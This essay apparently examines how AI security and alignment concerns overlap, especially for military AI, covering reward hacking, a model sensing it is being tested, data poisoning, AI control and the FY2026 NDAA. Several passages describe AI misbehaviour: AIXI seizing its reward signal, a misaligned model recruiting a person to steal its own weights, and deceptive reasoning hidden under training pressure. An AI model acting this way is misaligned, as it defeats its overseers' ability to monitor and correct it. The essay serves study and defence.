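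Yudkowsky's example is a file of passwords. A paranoid programmer encrypts the file and hides the key somewhere else, but an attacker who can trick the computer into decrypting the file still gets the passwords. A better programmer stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a password but cannot turn back into one, so it matters much less if a thief reads the file. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to an AI that might improve itself while its operators are asleep. He says they should build it to stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for approval, instead of guessing how fast it could improve.

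For Yudkowsky, what matters is less the adversary than the "optimization part". Any process that searches hard for particular outcomes can push a system into states that its designers never imagined. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares this with building a bridge, where an engineer needs to find just one design that stands up. A security engineer has a harder problem:

∃ d ∀ a : d survives a

In words, there must be a design d that survives every attack a that an opponent can think of. In alignment, the "attacks" include the AI's own plans. Arbital's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises a reward signal. AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal, and it would need no outsider's help to do so. Its inventor had imagined that programmers would control the signal and use it to train the agent to do what they wanted.

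FAR AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* applies this concern to how developers train models. Many methods use a helper model to train or check the main one, for instance by scoring its answers. If the helper has flaws, the main model may learn to exploit them, because training reinforces whatever scores well. The essay rates this risk as high for methods that train on a learned reward, and low to medium for methods that only imitate examples. These ratings are subjective, but the mechanism is well established.

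The essay also contains evidence for the charge. It reports that the safety community often assumed models would become robust on their own as they grew more capable. It suggests that an aligned main system with exploitable flaws "would not necessarily pose a danger", especially if the system could repair itself. This is hard to accept for a system that chooses targets, since an enemy could exploit the flaws long before they were repaired. Alignment researchers have long thought about adversaries, but they have usually treated the AI itself as the adversary.

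### Whether training is itself adversarial

Some alignment researchers think that even this borrows too much from computer security, because a training process is not an intelligent opponent. A filter that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block far fewer, because attackers adapt to it. But a training method that produces a well-behaved model 99% of the time will, they argue, keep doing so, because the mathematics of training does not change in response.

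These sceptics accept that users attack finished models and that a misaligned model would be an adversary. But they want to avoid creating such a model, and they think developers face no opponent while trying to do this. They also argue that good values need not withstand every possible input. Pain or starvation could make almost anyone behave badly, but we don't conclude that nobody has good values. They think the test of good values is whether a person or model steers away from such situations.

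Defenders of the security mindset reply that training searches an enormous number of possible models for one that scores well. The search is neutral, but developers choose the data and the scoring method, and a dangerous model might score as well as a safe one. If only a small fraction of possible models are safe, developers have to examine their choices as suspiciously as a security engineer would.

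The forum essay *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* argues that training can be adversarial even when nobody intends harm. Developers rely on assumptions, such as that reviewers will catch bad code. If a very capable system gets the highest reward for a program with a flaw that no reviewer can see, training reinforces the writing of invisible flaws. When the assumption is false in this way, the developers would have been better off with a less capable system. In the essay's example from biology, Michael Wade selected insect populations for low numbers. The insects did not limit their breeding, and some populations became more cannibalistic.

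A commenter on the essay objected that a false assumption can cause a disaster even in a system that learns nothing, such as a nuclear reactor. That seems right, and it suggests that the essay uses the word "adversarial" quite broadly. Both sides of the argument accept that training has no ill will but could produce something that does. They disagree about how often that would happen, and analogies with filters or insects cannot settle the question.

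A training method's 99% success rate stays at 99% only if nobody is adapting to the method. In a counter-AI operation, a state that can poison the training data may study the method, find the kind of example on which it fails, and plant more of those examples. Even if the sceptics are right about ordinary training, developers could be unwise to rely on their argument when a hostile state has access to the data.

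### A hostile model and a hostile state

Better training can prevent a hostile model, which exists only if something went wrong in training, but it cannot prevent a state from being hostile.

Developers can also do things to a model that nobody can do to a foreign intelligence service: copy it, put it through the same situation thousands of times, examine its internal activations and retrain it. These powers are weaker than they sound, because a model may notice that it is being tested. CNAS reports that on some misalignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, while the previous model did so less than 10% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed some of the internal activity linked to this awareness, the model misbehaved more.

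A misaligned model starts with better access than a state, because it is already inside the developer's network and may help write its successor's training data. A state has to break in or recruit an insider, but it can assign thousands of people to the task and keep trying for years. Other governments can threaten or bargain with a state, but nobody knows whether threats would work on a misaligned model.

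A misaligned AI could also work with a human attacker. Shah and colleagues mention one that recruits a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. A defence that assumes either that the model is loyal or that there are no outside attackers would fail against the two together.

### Compromise and misalignment in a military system

Withers, Kim and Chiu expect trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI. Adversarial compromise and misalignment both threaten that trust, and many of the same tools can detect either. A compromised model may also behave much like a misaligned one, which would make it hard for investigators of the burnt buses to tell the two apart.

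They draw two distinctions. Misalignment can arise from training without any attacker, and it may grow worse as a system becomes more capable. For example, an unreliable targeting system gets safer as it improves, but one that has learned to pick the wrong targets gets better at finding them. The first distinction is sound, but the second is less clear-cut because a poisoned model can also become more dangerous as it becomes more capable. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the largest agent carried out the planted command far more readily than the smallest.

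Armies have long experience with unreliable systems. In 1991, a timing error stopped an American Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran. Engineers can look for such an error in the code, but a model that has learned an unintended objective may give correct answers throughout testing and wrong ones only in use.

War could expose such a gap. Withers, Kim and Chiu argue that conflict creates unfamiliar situations, and that opponents deliberately create more of them. Military work also conflicts with models' usual training to be honest and harmless, because an army needs secrecy, deception and sometimes force, though only with proper authority. Fiction in the training data can influence a model, so the many stories about military AI turning on its operators might make such behaviour more likely.

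These arguments are plausible but have little direct evidence behind them. The three acknowledge that researchers have barely studied whether a military setting changes how often models misbehave. A fairly inexpensive test would be to give the same model matched civilian and military tasks, with and without an opponent who interferes.

### The opposite mistake

Security analysts can make the reverse error and treat misalignment as one more vulnerability. Banerjee and Aarne list misaligned AI agents as threat actors, alongside states, insiders and terrorists. Lin and colleagues describe an alignment problem that makes a model too trusting as a weakness attackers can exploit. Both descriptions are useful up to a point, but a vulnerability does harm only when somebody exploits it, whereas a misaligned model would still pursue the wrong objective even if an army kept every attacker out.

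Security teams usually remove a fault when they find it, but doing the same with an AI model can also backfire. If a model's written reasoning reveals a plan to deceive, training the model not to write such plans may hide the plan and leave the tendency to deceive in place. Withers, Kim and Chiu warn that government buyers could cause this by rejecting any model whose reasoning looks bad. Developers would then have an incentive to make the reasoning look better, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence.

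The reverse criticism is only partly fair to Banerjee and Aarne, because they recommend AI control, which is useful whatever the reason for distrusting a model. Shah and colleagues also recommend it. They took the idea from computer security, where defenders plan for an untrustworthy insider, so the two fields have already borrowed from each other successfully on this point.

### Which methods help with which problem

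| Method | Against misalignment | Against an outside attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting and monitoring what a model can do | Limits the harm, whatever the model's aims | Limits the harm from a hijacked or poisoned model, unless the attacker disables the monitor |
| Examining a model's internal activations | May reveal a hidden aim | May reveal a backdoor |
| Verifiable records of training | Show what the developer rewarded | Help to trace planted data |
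| Buying from two independent developers | Avoids relying on one model's faults | Avoids relying on one supplier, but both may have collected the same poisoned pages |
| Better objectives and supervision in training | Deals with the cause | Does little against later tampering |
| Signed weights and strict access controls | Do little, except against AI agents that tamper with other models | Make tampering much harder |
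| Several independent sensors | Do little about a wrong objective | Expose many decoys and painted patterns |

Withers, Kim and Chiu recommend several methods that help guard against both misaligned models and attackers. In their version of a control test, a red team plays a misaligned model. It gets the powers the model would have, such as sending emails or opening code repositories, and looks for ways to do harm that the safeguards miss. The results should also apply to a hijacked agent, which would have the same powers. Testing what happens when an attacker interferes with the safeguards themselves would require a second team outside the system.

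They also want test environments that closely imitate real military systems, independent evaluators, and cryptographic methods that let a developer prove how it trained a model without revealing its secrets. They suggest giving AI experts in private companies security clearances in advance, in case of an emergency. An investigator with training records could check for both planted data and badly chosen rewards, which would make it easier to establish the cause of a failure.

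Some measures help with one problem but worsen the other. Lin and colleagues note that openness about how a model works helps researchers find its faults, but can also help attackers find its weaknesses. Making a model more robust can also reduce its accuracy. In an example from FAR AI's essay, the image classifier that was best in 2022 at provably resisting small changes to its inputs was right on only 84% of unaltered images, compared with 91% for the best ordinary classifier. An army that accepts this trade-off will make more ordinary mistakes and fewer induced ones, which is worthwhile only if attacks are common or very damaging.

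### What American law requires

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, sets requirements for testing military AI. Withers, Kim and Chiu identify sections 1533, 1535 and 6603 as places to implement their recommendations.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), archived in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, required the Pentagon to set up a team by June 1, 2026 to write a standard framework for assessing the models it uses or may buy. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation of how developers built each model, and security requirements. The team must finish it by June 1, 2027, and the Pentagon must assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028.

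To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and meet other conditions. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA*, a commentary for the think tank LawAI, that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. They also worry that the deadlines are slow for a field where new frontier models appear many times a year.

Section 1535 requires a steering committee of senior officials to prepare a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" (bill text quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025). The committee must propose safeguards that keep appropriate decisions with people, and assess how adversaries' AI may develop. Its report is due on January 31, 2027, and the committee closes at the end of that year. The law required the committee to be created by April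 1, 2026, but Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of it by June 30. The Pentagon does not have to announce the committee, and the law gives it no staff or budget of its own.

ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* sets out separate duties for the intelligence agencies. Their chief AI officer, or another designated official, must set testing standards that are proportionate to risk and cover qualities such as safety and trustworthiness. The chief AI officer must also set standards for secure computing environments in which agencies can test models before acquiring them. Existing AI policies must apply as far as possible to publicly available models that agencies run on classified systems.

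Neither section 1533 nor section 6603 mentions misalignment or deception by a model. The act is much more explicit about attackers elsewhere. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) reproduces a requirement for a Pentagon-wide security policy within 180 days, covering model tampering, prompt injection, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks, among other threats. Section 1532 bans the Pentagon from using AI from DeepSeek and from countries including China and Russia, with case-by-case waivers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. American lawmakers have thus addressed hostile states more explicitly than hostile models, which is the opposite of what the charge against alignment researchers would suggest.

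The Pentagon could correct this, because section 1533 lets the team add anything else it considers appropriate to the framework, but its leaders may not want to. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy also set up a board to remove barriers to faster adoption, and Lawfare warned that the framework might therefore put less emphasis on safety than the law suggests. The House Armed Services Committee's draft for the 2027 act covers both speed and safety, with a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The reporting programme would be most useful if units had to report a failure before anyone knew whether an attacker had caused it.
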